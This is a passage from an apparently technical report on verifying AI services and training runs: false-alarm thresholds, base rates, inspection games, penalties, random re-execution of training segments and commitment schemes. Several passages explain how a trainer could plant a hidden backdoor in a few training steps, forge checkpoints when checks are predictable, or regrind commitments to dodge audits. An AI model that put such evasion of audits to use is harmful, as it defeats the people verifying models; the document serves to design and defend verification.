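| 2.33 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 101.5 |
| 3.03 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 3.80 | 2.1 | 0.07 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

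A threshold of 2.33 gives the conventional false-alarm rate of 1%, but here it is worse than having no test, even when the two errors cost the same. In the ten-to-one case, the verifier gains little from any threshold, since the best one reduces the total cost only from 10 to 8.6. That verifier would do better to collect more evidence, which would raise μ.

These calculations treat every flag as an accusation. If someone reviews each flag before making an accusation, A should be the cost of the review plus the cost of an accusation multiplied by the chance that the review fails to clear an honest provider.

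### The slope of the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows the same trade-off. Lowering the threshold slightly from τ raises the detection rate in proportion to p₁(τ) and the false-alarm rate in proportion to p₀(τ), so the slope of the curve at that point is the likelihood ratio p₁(τ) / p₀(τ). At the best operating point, the slope equals [(1 − π) / π] × [A / M].

For μ = 3, the equal-cost threshold is the point on the curve where the false-alarm rate is 0.12%, the detection rate is 49%, and the slope is 99. At the ten-to-one threshold, the rates are 0.007% and 21%, and the slope is 990. A slope of 99 means that accepting another 0.01 percentage points of false alarms is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least 0.99 percentage points.

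Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* draws straight lines with this slope across the graph. All points on one line have the same expected cost, and lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected costs. The best threshold is at the point where the curve touches the line with the lowest expected cost it can reach. The method also works for comparing several tests, because any test whose curve doesn't touch the lowest line reached by any of them, in expected cost, can be discarded for those costs and that prior.

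A verifier can also work backwards from a threshold to the judgements it implies. The conventional 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33, where the slope is about 12. If 1% of providers tamper, a verifier who uses this threshold is acting as if a miss were about eight times as bad as a false accusation. If the two errors are equally bad, the same threshold suits a population in which nearly 8% of providers tamper. Few verifiers who choose 1% have made either judgement, but an accused provider is entitled to ask which one they would defend.

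### How often a flag is right

If the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, then

share of flagged providers who tampered = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

This formula gives the 43% calculated earlier for 10 cheats among 1,000 providers and a threshold of 2.33. The share depends strongly on the prior and the threshold:

| Prior | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.03 | Threshold 3.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
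| 0.1% | 7% | 29% | 75% |
| 1% | 43% | 80% | 97% |
| 5% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% | 98% | 99.7% |

Better detection alone cannot make up for too many false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by D/F, which is at most 1/F because D cannot exceed 1. If F and the prior are both 1%, a flagged provider is only about 50% likely to have tampered, even if the test detects all tampering. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the check for 4-bit weights has a false-alarm rate of about 5% per query, so one suspicious answer can multiply the odds by at most about 20.

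Axelsson made this argument about alarms for computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records, 66% of the alarms are right if the detector catches every intrusion. A detector that catches only 70% of intrusions does almost as well, at 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are right, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Citing studies of operators in industrial plants, he expected staff to ignore the alarms long before accuracy fell that low.

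*IMMACULATE* (2026), which scores individual requests to an AI service, reports detecting at least 1.3% of requests answered by a quantized model and more than 40% of those answered by a substitute model, with a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. A single flag therefore multiplies the odds of quantization by at least 1,300, enough to raise a 1% prior to 93%. An auditor can make up for the low detection rate by checking many requests.

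That conclusion holds only if the verifier can justify the false-alarm rate, which nobody could measure directly because the experiments covered only thousands of honest requests and produced no false alarms. By the rule of three, 3,000 honest requests with no false alarms would support a rate below one in 1,000, and the guaranteed multiplier would fall from 1,300 to 13. A flagged provider with a 1% prior would then be about 12% likely to have quantized its model.

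### Why a high AUC can mislead

The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most a hundredth of the total, although most accusations should be made at rates that low.

Suppose one test follows the standard example with μ = 3, so its AUC is 0.98. A second test looks for a trace that honest work never leaves and that appears in 90% of tampered cases. It can't distinguish the other 10% from honest work, so its AUC is lower, at 0.95. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the second test catches 90% of tampered cases and the first catches 46%. The first test catches more only once the false-alarm rate reaches about 5%. Provost and Fawcett give a similar example with three tests, each of which is the best choice under a different limit on false alarms.

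Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. If honest cases outnumber dishonest ones by 999 to 1, a rule that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate.

It is better to limit the false-alarm rate first and then compare detection rates, as *API-TAIL* does with its 10% limit. That limit is suitable for comparing methods, but a flag from a test with that false-alarm rate would multiply the odds of tampering by at most 10, which is too little to justify accusing a provider when the prior probability of tampering is low.

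### When the parties disagree about costs or priors

Providers and customers have opposite interests in the size of A and M, and reliable data on the prior are scarce. One solution is to calculate the threshold for every plausible combination of values. Suppose the parties agree only that the prior is between 0.5% and 5%, and that a false accusation is between one and ten times as bad as a miss. K then lies between 19 and 1,990, and for μ = 3 the threshold lies between 2.48 and 4.03. Every combination in these ranges passes a score below 2.48 and flags a score above 4.03. However, 55% of tampered cases score between the two, where the result depends on which values the parties choose.

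Alternatively, the parties can fix the false-alarm rate in the contract before anyone sees a score, so that they don't have to agree on a prior. Cen and Alur call the permitted rate the *tolerance* of an audit and warn about rules that leave it out. They point out that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits to be "statistically significant" without specifying a null hypothesis. A contract for AI services should state the tolerance and the honest deployments it applies to. It should also state the smallest departure that matters to the customer and how often the test must detect it, because a test that never flags anyone satisfies any limit on false alarms.

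The verifier can also leave some cases undecided, as Neyman and Pearson allowed, and the cost calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a more thorough check would settle any case at a cost of 0.2 misses, and a false accusation costs ten misses. The verifier should then pass a provider when P is below 20%, flag it when P is above 98%, and order the check in between. With a 1% prior and μ = 3, these limits correspond to scores of 2.57 and 4.33. Among 1,000 providers, about five honest ones and six cheats would go to the check, and the total cost would fall from 8.6 to 5.6.

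*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a similar compromise for computer networks, in which the operator waits after an alarm instead of acting on it immediately or ignoring it. An "indeterminate" verdict still burdens the provider. Kaplow notes that even a defendant who eventually wins has paid for the proceedings, so the honest provider's time and any damage from rumours should count against the further check.

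### Using a prior against a named party

The best evidence for a prior would be a random sample of similar providers whose conduct investigators later established, but published audits don't meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues found failures at 11 of 24 endpoints, but that 46% rate is not a reliable prior for unofficial resellers in general. The endpoints belonged to only three resellers, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and Zhang and colleagues decline to extend the result to the 14 other resellers they identified.

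The failure rate of a test also differs from the rate of tampering, because the test makes errors. If it has detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the estimated rate of tampering is

(observed failure rate − F) / (D − F).

If 46% of endpoints fail, the estimated share that were tampered with is about 48% when D = 90% and F = 5%. If F is 20% instead, the estimate falls to about 37%. Other evidence can be more specific to the provider, such as past confirmed violations or a price below the cost of running the advertised model.

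Ignoring the prior leads to avoidable errors, some terrible for the accused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million, a figure that wrongly treated the deaths as independent. The figure also needed to be compared with the chance that a mother would kill two babies, which the same crude method puts at about 1 in 100 million. On these numbers, natural deaths were more likely than murder, but the jury convicted her, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimize the expected costs of their decisions, and derives from this aim a threshold for finding guilt and the prior a judge should start with.

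Opponents reply that a person should not be convicted because of how others behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet most people think it would be wrong for the organizers to win a lawsuit on that basis alone. The choice of comparison group is also disputable, because the same company may be an unofficial reseller, a registered business and a firm with a clean record, and each description suggests a different prior.

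A low prior is no substitute for the presumption of innocence. *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (Laudan, 2013) argues that the presumption has nothing to do with assigning a low probability to guilt. Kaplow shows that when the purpose is to deter future cheating, the best threshold depends on how people respond to it, not on the prior.

As the objection about group membership claims, a group's prior measurably affects its honest members. With equal costs and μ = 3, a 46% prior lowers the threshold to 1.56 and gives an honest reseller a 6% false-alarm rate. An honest provider from a group with a 1% prior has a 0.12% rate. The reseller is about 50 times as likely to be flagged for the same conduct, purely because of what its competitors do.

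This is a good reason to set one threshold for everyone covered by the same agreement, using a prior for the whole population, and to use group-specific priors only to decide whom to audit more often. The prior still matters when judging a particular case, because a score of 2.33 means an 11% probability of tampering if the prior is 1% and a 91% probability if the prior is 46%.

The verifier can leave that judgement to whoever decides the case by reporting the likelihood ratio and the smallest prior that would support the charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a paternity case in which a genetic match had a 1 in 1,121 chance of occurring in an unrelated man. The probability of paternity exceeded 90% for any prior above about 0.8%, so the parties had little reason to argue over the exact prior. In the standard example with μ = 3, a score of 4 puts the probability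 of tampering above 90% for any prior above 0.5%, while a score of 2.33 requires a prior above 43%.

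## Set the false-alarm rate when cheating responds to it

The calculations so far assume that the test does not change the prior. But a provider who knows about the test will consider it before deciding whether to cheat, so a stricter test can lower the prior. Inspection games are mathematical models of this decision. They date from research on arms control in the 1960s, and analysts have since applied them to accounting and environmental monitoring. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as a hypothesis test on data that the inspected party may have manipulated to hide a violation.

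### When honesty pays better than cheating

The provider can be honest or cheat, and the test can flag the provider or not. The provider's gain or loss in each case is:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −e |
| Cheating | +d | −b |

Here d is what the provider gains by cheating undetected, b is the loss if the test catches it, and e is the loss from a false alarm. Let α be the false-alarm rate and D the detection rate. An honest provider then expects −αe, and a cheating one expects (1 − D)d − Db. Honesty pays better when

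−αe > (1 − D)d − Db, or D > (d + αe) / (d + b).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this deterrence condition for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. Suppose the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating and the verifier penalizes every flagged provider the same whether or not it cheated, so d = 1 and b = e = 9. To deter cheating, the test has to catch 10.9% of cheats if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and 19% if the rate is 10%. False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize honest providers too, so a provider has less to lose by cheating. With these penalties, a test that flags providers at random deters no one, however many it flags.

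Verifiers usually audit only some providers. If the probability of an audit is q, an honest provider expects −qαe and a cheat expects d − qD(d + b), so the condition becomes

D > (d/q + αe) / (d + b).

With q = 0.2 and α = 1%, the required detection rate rises from 10.9% to 50.9%. If the verifier audits 10% of providers or fewer, these penalties can't deter cheating even with a perfect test.

On a graph of the ROC curve, the condition is a straight line, and every point above the line deters. To spare honest providers, the verifier should choose the highest threshold at which the curve is still on or above the line. In the standard example with μ = 3, d = 1 and b = e = 9, these thresholds are:

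| Share of providers audited | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False flags per 1,000 honest providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.28 | 0.0009% | 10% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3.84 | 0.006% | 20% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 0.14% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 12% | 1.93 | 2.7% | 86% | 3 |
| 10% | None deters | – | – | – |

Auditing fewer providers leads to more false flags, because each audit must then be much more sensitive in order to deter cheating. A verifier who audits every provider can miss nine cheats in ten and still make cheating unprofitable.

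With a weak test (μ = 1), a verifier who audits every provider needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% to deter cheating. If the verifier audits only 20% of providers, no threshold deters cheating, so the verifier has to audit more of them, collect more evidence in each audit or raise the penalty.

### Why the verifier's own costs drop out

The previous section chose a threshold based on how much each error would harm the verifier and the customer. In an inspection game, those harms no longer determine the threshold. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarizes a two-step solution by Avenhaus and colleagues. In the first step, the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate, assumes that the inspected party will cheat in whatever way is hardest to detect, and chooses the test with the highest detection rate against that worst case. For example, when measurement errors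 are normally distributed and the cheater can spread a fixed amount of tampering over many measurements, the best test adds up the discrepancies. Repeating this step for every false-alarm rate gives a worst-case ROC curve.

The second step finds the false-alarm rate. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) show in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* that it lies where this curve meets the deterrence line. At that point, the inspected party gains equally from honesty and cheating. Its position depends on the curve and on the inspected party's payoffs d, b and e, but not on the inspector's losses from errors.

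When a verifier can't commit to a threshold in advance, giving more weight to false accusations leads to more cheating but doesn't change the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the verifier audits every provider and that μ, d, b and e are as in the table. If nobody cheated, every flag would be false and the verifier would do best to stop flagging, which would make cheating profitable. If many providers cheated, the verifier would lower the threshold until cheating was no longer profitable. The equilibrium threshold is 4.28. By the cost rule of the previous section, a verifier that considers the two errors equally bad chooses this threshold when about one provider in 4,200 cheats. If it considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is the same but about one provider in 420 cheats.

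Avenhaus and Zamir found the same pattern when they calculated equilibria for a plant operator who might divert nuclear material over two accounting periods. In one set of calculations, as the inspector's loss from an alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.8 times the loss from a missed diversion, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 15%, but the probability of diversion rose from 6% to 70%. In another set, heavier penalties for the operator let the inspector accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. As the penalty rose from 0.4 to 6 times the gain from an undetected diversion, the false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 1.7% and the share of diversions missed rose from 14% to 84%, while the probability of diversion fell from 87% to 41%.

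### Announcing the test and keeping to it

The verifier can eliminate the remaining cheating by announcing the test in advance and committing to it. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses a version in which the inspector announces which observations will raise an alarm, and the inspected party then decides whether to comply. The equilibrium false-alarm rate is the same as without the announcement, but the inspected party always complies. Avenhaus and Okada note that several international safeguards systems already work this way.

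At that false-alarm rate, the inspected party always complies, even though it would do just as well by cheating. Avenhaus and Zamir point out that if the inspector made the test very slightly stricter, the inspected party would strictly prefer to comply. A real verifier should allow a wider margin, since nobody knows the payoffs exactly.

For an AI service, the verifier would announce the threshold, the audit probability and the penalty, but not which requests or training segments it will check. A provider who knows the threshold may try to stay just below it. The verifier can make this harder by announcing a range instead and choosing the threshold at random from it.

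This commitment is hard to keep once cheating stops. Suppose a verifier audits everyone with the equal-cost threshold of 3.03, which catches 49% of cheats. Providers expect to lose by cheating, so they stop. After a few years without a confirmed case, the verifier lowers its prior from 1% to one in 100,000 and, following the cost rule, raises the threshold to about 5.34. The test now catches only about 1% of cheats, and a provider can expect to keep 90% of the gain from cheating. Each threshold was reasonable given the prior at the time, but raising it made cheating worthwhile again. A verifier who wants to deter cheating should not relax the test just because the test has made cheating rare.

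### When every flag is false

If the test deters all deliberate cheating and nobody breaks the agreement by accident, every remaining flag is a false alarm. The prior probability of guilt is zero, so even a very high likelihood ratio leaves the posterior at zero. The verifier would be punishing honest providers to deter cheating.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes a milder case. In the 1980s, American officials wanted arms-control verification that would give unambiguous evidence of Soviet violations. O'Neill compared two imaginary tests. The original reported "guilty" for 30% of violators and 20% of compliant states, and the improved one did so for 76% and 10%. A "guilty" result from the improved test was therefore stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the improved test also deterred more states, which cut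 the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%. Because violations were now rarer, a "guilty" result was less certain to be correct, and the probability of a violation after one fell from 63% to 50%.

This is a problem if a judge punishes only providers who are more likely than not to have cheated. Where deterrence works, the judge will acquit everyone. Providers who foresee this no longer expect to lose b when the test flags them, so cheating becomes worthwhile again.

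One solution is for the contract to impose the penalty as a charge for exceeding the threshold, with no finding of dishonesty. With 20% of providers audited and the threshold of 3.00 from the table, an honest provider would lose on average about 0.25% of what it would have gained by cheating, and could include that cost in its price. The few honest providers who are flagged would still lose nine times that gain, which many people would find unfair even if everyone had accepted the rule in advance. Announcing that they had cheated would also be false.

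A review that collects new evidence is fairer and can strengthen deterrence. If it refunds honest providers enough to reduce e from 9 to 1, the detection rate needed at α = 10% falls from 19% to 11%. This works only if the review still penalizes cheats, and a review that merely takes into account the low prior probability of cheating will clear them too.

### Using penalties to reduce checking

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to model training, with a scheme for a blockchain that pays trainers for completed work. As in the original Proof-of-Learning, the trainer commits to its checkpoints and the verifier repeats some of the stages between them, but the verifier now picks stages at random instead of choosing those with the largest changes to the weights. Researchers had shown that cheats could forge a training record within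 the tolerance that the original scheme allows for numerical differences. Zhao and colleagues remove most of this tolerance by prescribing the random seeds. They also set a more modest goal called *incentive security*, which requires that cheating never earn more than honest training, even if some cheats go uncaught.

Suppose that honest training costs M and earns a reward R, and that a trainer caught cheating loses the reward and pays a penalty of γR. A trainer who skips all the work saves M if nobody notices. If the verifier does notice, the trainer ends up worse off than an honest one by R − M + γR. With no false alarms, the deterrence condition becomes

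D > M / [R(1 + γ)].

If the reward is twice the cost of training, the verifier has to catch 50% of such trainers when there is no penalty, and 25% when the penalty equals the reward.

The full analysis also covers trainers who skip only part of the work, and trainers who race each other for the reward, where skipping work helps a cheat finish first. Without a penalty, the number of stages the verifier must check grows with the logarithm of the total number of stages. With a penalty comparable to the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough. For a run of 1,000 stages with R = 2M, mild competition, and a verifier who recognizes every dishonest stage it repeats, the paper's formulas show that honesty is guaranteed with 16 checks if there is no penalty, six if the penalty is a tenth of the reward, and one if it equals the reward. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. In the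 paper's experiments on small image classifiers, honest training was the most profitable choice even with one check and no penalty, as long as there was no competition.

The scheme assumes that honest work always passes. As the first section described, this is realistic only if the parties control the hardware and software closely enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machines may round differently, and suggest high precision and a tolerance too small for any useful attack. If honest work sometimes fails, the trainer loses the reward and the penalty after already paying for the computation, so a false alarm costs an honest trainer more than being caught costs a cheat. An honest trainer then expects a profit only if

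α < (1 − M/R) / (1 + γ).

With R = 2M, the false-alarm rate for the whole run must stay below 25% if the penalty equals the reward, and below 5% if the penalty is nine times the reward. Above these limits, the penalty drives honest trainers away. Running fewer checks also lowers the false-alarm rate. If each check independently failed 0.5% of honest stages, 16 checks would reject 7.7% of honest runs, while a single check would reject 0.5%.

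The verifier also needs a reason to do the work. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking costs anything and verifiers report only "success" or "fail", trainers and verifiers cannot all be reliably honest in equilibrium. When every trainer is honest, a verifier saves money by reporting success without looking, a problem known as the *Verifier's Dilemma*. They solve it by having the trainer run some stages with one of two alternative seeds and paying verifiers for identifying which seed it used. Verifiers who skip the checks miss these stages or guess wrongly, and lose money. In the experiments, checking 50 of 1,000 stages took each verifier about 6% of the training time, or about 30% in total for the scheme's five verifiers.

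### Where the assumptions fail

To apply the deterrence condition, the verifier must know what the provider stands to gain. If the gain is 3 instead of 1 and the penalties stay at 9, the detection rate needed at α = 1% rises from 10.9% to 25.8%. Providers also differ, so a test that deters most of them may not deter a few. O'Neill includes this uncertainty in his model, which is why some states still cheat under the improved test. In another of his examples, a better test increased cheating from 12.5% to 14.3% because the inspector used it to avoid false accusations and became more cautious.

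A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may value the attack far more than the reward for training. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 50 checks in a run of 1,000 stages, one verifier passes a run with 184 or more corrupted stages at most about 1% of the time, but could pass a run with only ten corrupted stages up to 78% of the time. The scheme therefore protects against such a trainer only if a few corrupted stages can't do serious harm, a question the paper leaves to future work.

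Penalties must also be collectable. If a provider loses nothing when caught, no test can deter it. If the most it can lose equals the gain from cheating, and false alarms cost it the same amount, a verifier who audits everyone must catch 50.5% of cheats at α = 1%. A verifier who audits only a fifth of providers cannot deter them. An unofficial reseller who can close an account and open another under a new name may be in this position. Zhao and colleagues require trainers to deposit the penalty in advance, which ensures it can be collected but limits it to what honest trainers can afford to lock up.

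People may not respond to incentives as the model predicts. Avenhaus compared a similar game with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. The model predicts that the share of passengers inspected should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly agreed. It also predicts that fines should cover the cost of inspection, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare-dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them, and that the inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. AI providers could also avoid being caught if they can recognize a verifier's requests and answer only those honestly.

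In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, people copy others who seem to be doing better, instead of calculating their best strategy, and social norms also influence them. Cheating would then decline gradually after a verifier tightened its test, as providers saw others being penalized. The verifier shouldn't assume that the prior falls to zero on the day it announces the new rules.

Finally, some departures are accidental. Avenhaus mentions passengers who leave their monthly ticket at home, and reports that including them doesn't change the solution of the game much, but accidental departures do affect how a flag should be interpreted. Suppose the test deters all deliberate cheating, but 0.5% of providers have a bug that shifts their scores as much as tampering would. At the threshold of 3.00, about 65% of flagged providers would have departed from the agreement, although none would have cheated.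 Penalties may encourage such providers to test their software more carefully, but a penalty designed to make fraud unprofitable is likely to be too harsh for a bug.

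## Choose which parts of a run to re-execute

The deterrence condition uses the detection rate for a whole training run, but a verifier can usually afford to repeat only a few of its segments. Tampering can then escape because the verifier never checks the altered segment, or because the verifier checks it and the score stays below the threshold. For a single altered segment,

detection rate = P(the verifier checks it) × P(its score exceeds the threshold, if checked).

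Suppose a trainer alters one of 1,000 segments and the verifier picks ten at random, which gives a 1% chance of checking the altered one. If scores follow the standard example with μ = 3 and the threshold is 2.33, a check flags the altered segment 75% of the time, so the overall chance of detection is 0.75%. A score that always flagged the altered segment when checked would raise that only to 1%, while checking 100 segments with the original score would raise it to 7.5%.

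If the parties can reproduce training to the last bit, they only need to choose which segments to re-run. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers published a *hash* (a short digital fingerprint) for every training step, so that anyone can re-run any step on ordinary hardware and compare the result. This reproducibility made the model's matrix multiplications several times slower than in standard software. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), exact reproduction added only 13% to 50% to the training time of a model with 7 billion parameters, but the verifier needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

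### How many segments to check

Let *s* be the share of a run's segments that the trainer faked. One random check misses all of them with probability 1 − *s*. If the verifier makes *k* checks and never picks the same segment twice, each miss removes an honest segment from the pool and makes the next check slightly more likely to succeed. Therefore

P(all k checks miss) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ.

To catch 95% of runs with 10% of their segments faked, the verifier needs 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so *k* must be at least 29. The clean-record formula for false alarms uses the same arithmetic, so 3/*s* is again a good approximation for *k* when *s* is small. The next table gives exact figures for a run of 1,000 segments, assuming every faked segment fails when checked.

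| Faked segments out of 1,000 | Caught with 10 checks | Caught with 29 checks | Checks needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 100 | 65% | 95% | 29 |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 258 |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 950 |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the same 65% chance of detection for a customer who checks 1% of 1,000 blocks when a provider has altered 10% of them. If a check flags a faked segment only with probability *r*, the bound becomes (1 − *sr*)ᵏ. In the standard example with a threshold of 2.33, the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 39 for μ = 3 and to more than 320 for μ = 1.

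The formula appeared early in this field, in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), which was written at Germany's federal office for information security. The paper approximates the chance that tampering escapes detection as exp(−*af*), where *a* is the number of altered segments and *f* is the fraction of segments that the verifier checks. If a trainer alters five of 2,500 segments and the verifier checks 50, the verifier will miss the tampering about 90% of the time.

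### Widespread and isolated tampering

Random checks work well against a trainer who cheats to save money. To save 10% of the computation, the trainer has to skip about 10% of it, so 29 checks will probably find a skipped part. With penalties like those in the previous section, even fewer checks can make such cheating unprofitable.

A trainer who wants to plant a hidden behaviour may need to alter much less. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, an attacker altered 100 of 10,000 training steps for each of ten chosen inputs. The model's answer changed on all ten, while its overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. If a run were divided into 100 segments and an attacker with one target fitted those 100 steps into one of them, re-executing ten segments at random would miss the altered one 90% of the time.

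A verifier can't detect an altered segment by checking later ones, even though the alteration changes every later checkpoint. Xia and colleagues point out that each later segment starts from the altered weights that the trainer recorded, and honest training from those weights passes the check. The number of altered segments is also a poor measure of the damage. Berghoff notes that a trainer can run many extra steps on poisoned data within one segment and report the usual number, and only a check of that segment would reveal the extra steps.

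Checks on a provider's answers have the same weakness. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split one answer from Llama-2-70B into 163 blocks of computation and had the provider prove five of them cryptographically. The first and last blocks were always included because they tie the computation to the customer's prompt and the returned answer. The verifier picked the other three at random from the remaining 161, so it had only a 1.9% chance of finding a single false block among them. If the provider repeated the same fault in every answer, 160 independent audits would have a 95% chance of catching it. But a training run happens only once, so the verifier has to make all its checks on that run.

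### Re-execution and statistics compared

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested the (1 − *s*)ᵏ bound on real training runs. Their system, SciCheck, combines re-execution with a statistical screen. They used three small architectures: a multilayer perceptron that classifies particle-physics data, a convolutional network that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that reconstructs handwritten digits. They trained each at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, of which 405 were honest.

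Some dishonest trainers reversed the sign of a share *s* of the *gradient*, the adjustments that training computes for the weights. Others corrupted a share *s* of the training examples by swapping labels or inverting images. The rest skipped the last share *s* of the run, submitted their last genuine checkpoint again for every skipped step, and filled in the statistical record with slightly altered copies of earlier entries. In each case *s* was 10%, 30% or 50%.

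The verifier trained a reference model and compared its statistics, such as the size of the gradient at each step, with those that the trainer reported. It also re-executed ten random segments of 50 steps each and computed

error = (distance between the re-run's final weights and the submitted ones) / (distance the re-run moved).

The error is near 0 for an honestly computed segment and 1 for a segment that the trainer never computed, because the submitted weights didn't change. The verifier set the tolerance to ten times the largest error it found when re-executing segments of its own reference run, with a minimum of 0.0001.

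| Result | Perceptron | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Missed: reversed gradient signs, any *s* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed: corrupted examples, any *s* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed: 10% of the run fabricated | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Missed: 30% fabricated | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Missed: 50% fabricated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reversed signs and corrupted examples affect every segment, so any check finds them. For fabricated runs, the upper bounds on the share that escapes ten checks are 35%, 3% and 0.1% for the three severities, and most of the results are close to these. The exception is the convolutional network with 10% of segments fabricated, where 22 of 45 runs passed re-execution. Nguyen and colleagues traced each one and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten checks had landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of that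 was 30% per run, so one would expect about 14 such runs. The probability of getting 21 or more is about 1%, but with nine combinations of architecture and severity, one unlucky result is not surprising.

In the remaining run, the verifier did check a partly fabricated segment. The trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the resulting error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

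The tolerance was this loose because the GPU routines for convolutional networks don't give identical results each time. Across the verifiers' reference runs for this architecture, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a trainer could submit weights that are wrong by more than four-fifths of the distance they should have moved during the segment. That tolerance would still catch a segment with no training, but it could miss subtler changes. The tolerance was also sometimes too tight, and re-execution rejected about 3% of honest runs. In two follow-up experiments with new reference runs, it rejected none. Because the tolerance is ten times the largest error from one reference run, the rates of missed tampering and false rejections both depend heavily on that run, so a verifier should calibrate on several.

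The statistical screen added almost nothing to these results. Re-execution alone did equally well on two architectures and slightly better on the convolutional network, where the screen added false alarms. Statistics can catch some tampering without any checkpoints. Reversing a share *s* of the signs multiplies one measure of the gradient's consistency by about (1 − 2*s*)², which reduces it to 16% of its value in an honest run when *s* is 30%. But on fabricated runs, none of the three anomaly detectors did much better than guessing, with an AUC of at most 0.56 on every architecture, because the trainer supplies the statistics and can copy genuine ones.

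The false-alarm rates of 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% quoted earlier come from using this screen without re-execution. For each architecture, one reference run that happened to be atypical caused most of the excess over the intended 5%. The screen is also slow, because the reference run is as long as the training it checks. Verifying one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, whereas re-executing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

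The largest of these models has 500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model, and each architecture was paired with only one dataset. The fabricating trainers all used the same method, and none tried to submit weights that would fall just within the tolerance, so the results don't show how well re-execution would catch a trainer who designs a forgery to pass the check.

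### Commit to the record before drawing the checks

The bound holds only if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will check. A trainer who knew the ten segments in advance could invent a starting checkpoint for each, train honestly from there to the end of the segment, and fabricate the other 990 segments. The trainer would pass all ten checks after doing only 1% of the training.

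The trainer must commit to the whole record before anyone draws the segments to re-run. It does this by hashing every checkpoint, combining the hashes into a single hash and publishing that. Once the segments are drawn, the trainer hands over their checkpoints, and the verifier confirms that they match the published hash before re-running anything. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that hashes let a trainer commit without revealing confidential data. The trainer discloses the data later, on isolated computers that both parties trust. The proposal also suggests committing to the training data and settings before training begins, which would make it harder to invent a record afterwards that leads to the same weights.

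The draw must not depend only on data that the trainer controls. If the commitment determines which segments are drawn, the trainer can alter it slightly, check the resulting selection, and repeat until the selection misses the segments where it cheated. Lim and Yong tried this attack on their own system with the small model GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, an attacker would need about a quarter of a second on average to get past an audit that catches 95% of cheats.

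A public *randomness beacon*, a network that publishes an unpredictable number every few seconds, avoids this problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol in which the owner of a dataset registers a commitment with several independent servers, and a beacon value published afterwards selects the sample. The owner could still register several commitments and show only the one with the most favorable sample. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 10%, a single commitment has a 35% chance of yielding a sample with no bad items, but with five commitments the chance that at least one does is 88%.

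The protocol therefore allows one commitment per agreed name. An owner might also see an unfavourable draw, abandon the commitment and blame a faulty server. To deal with this, the verifier asks the servers directly what the owner registered, and the audit fails if the owner doesn't disclose the selected items. A verifier of training runs should likewise count a missing checkpoint as a failed check.

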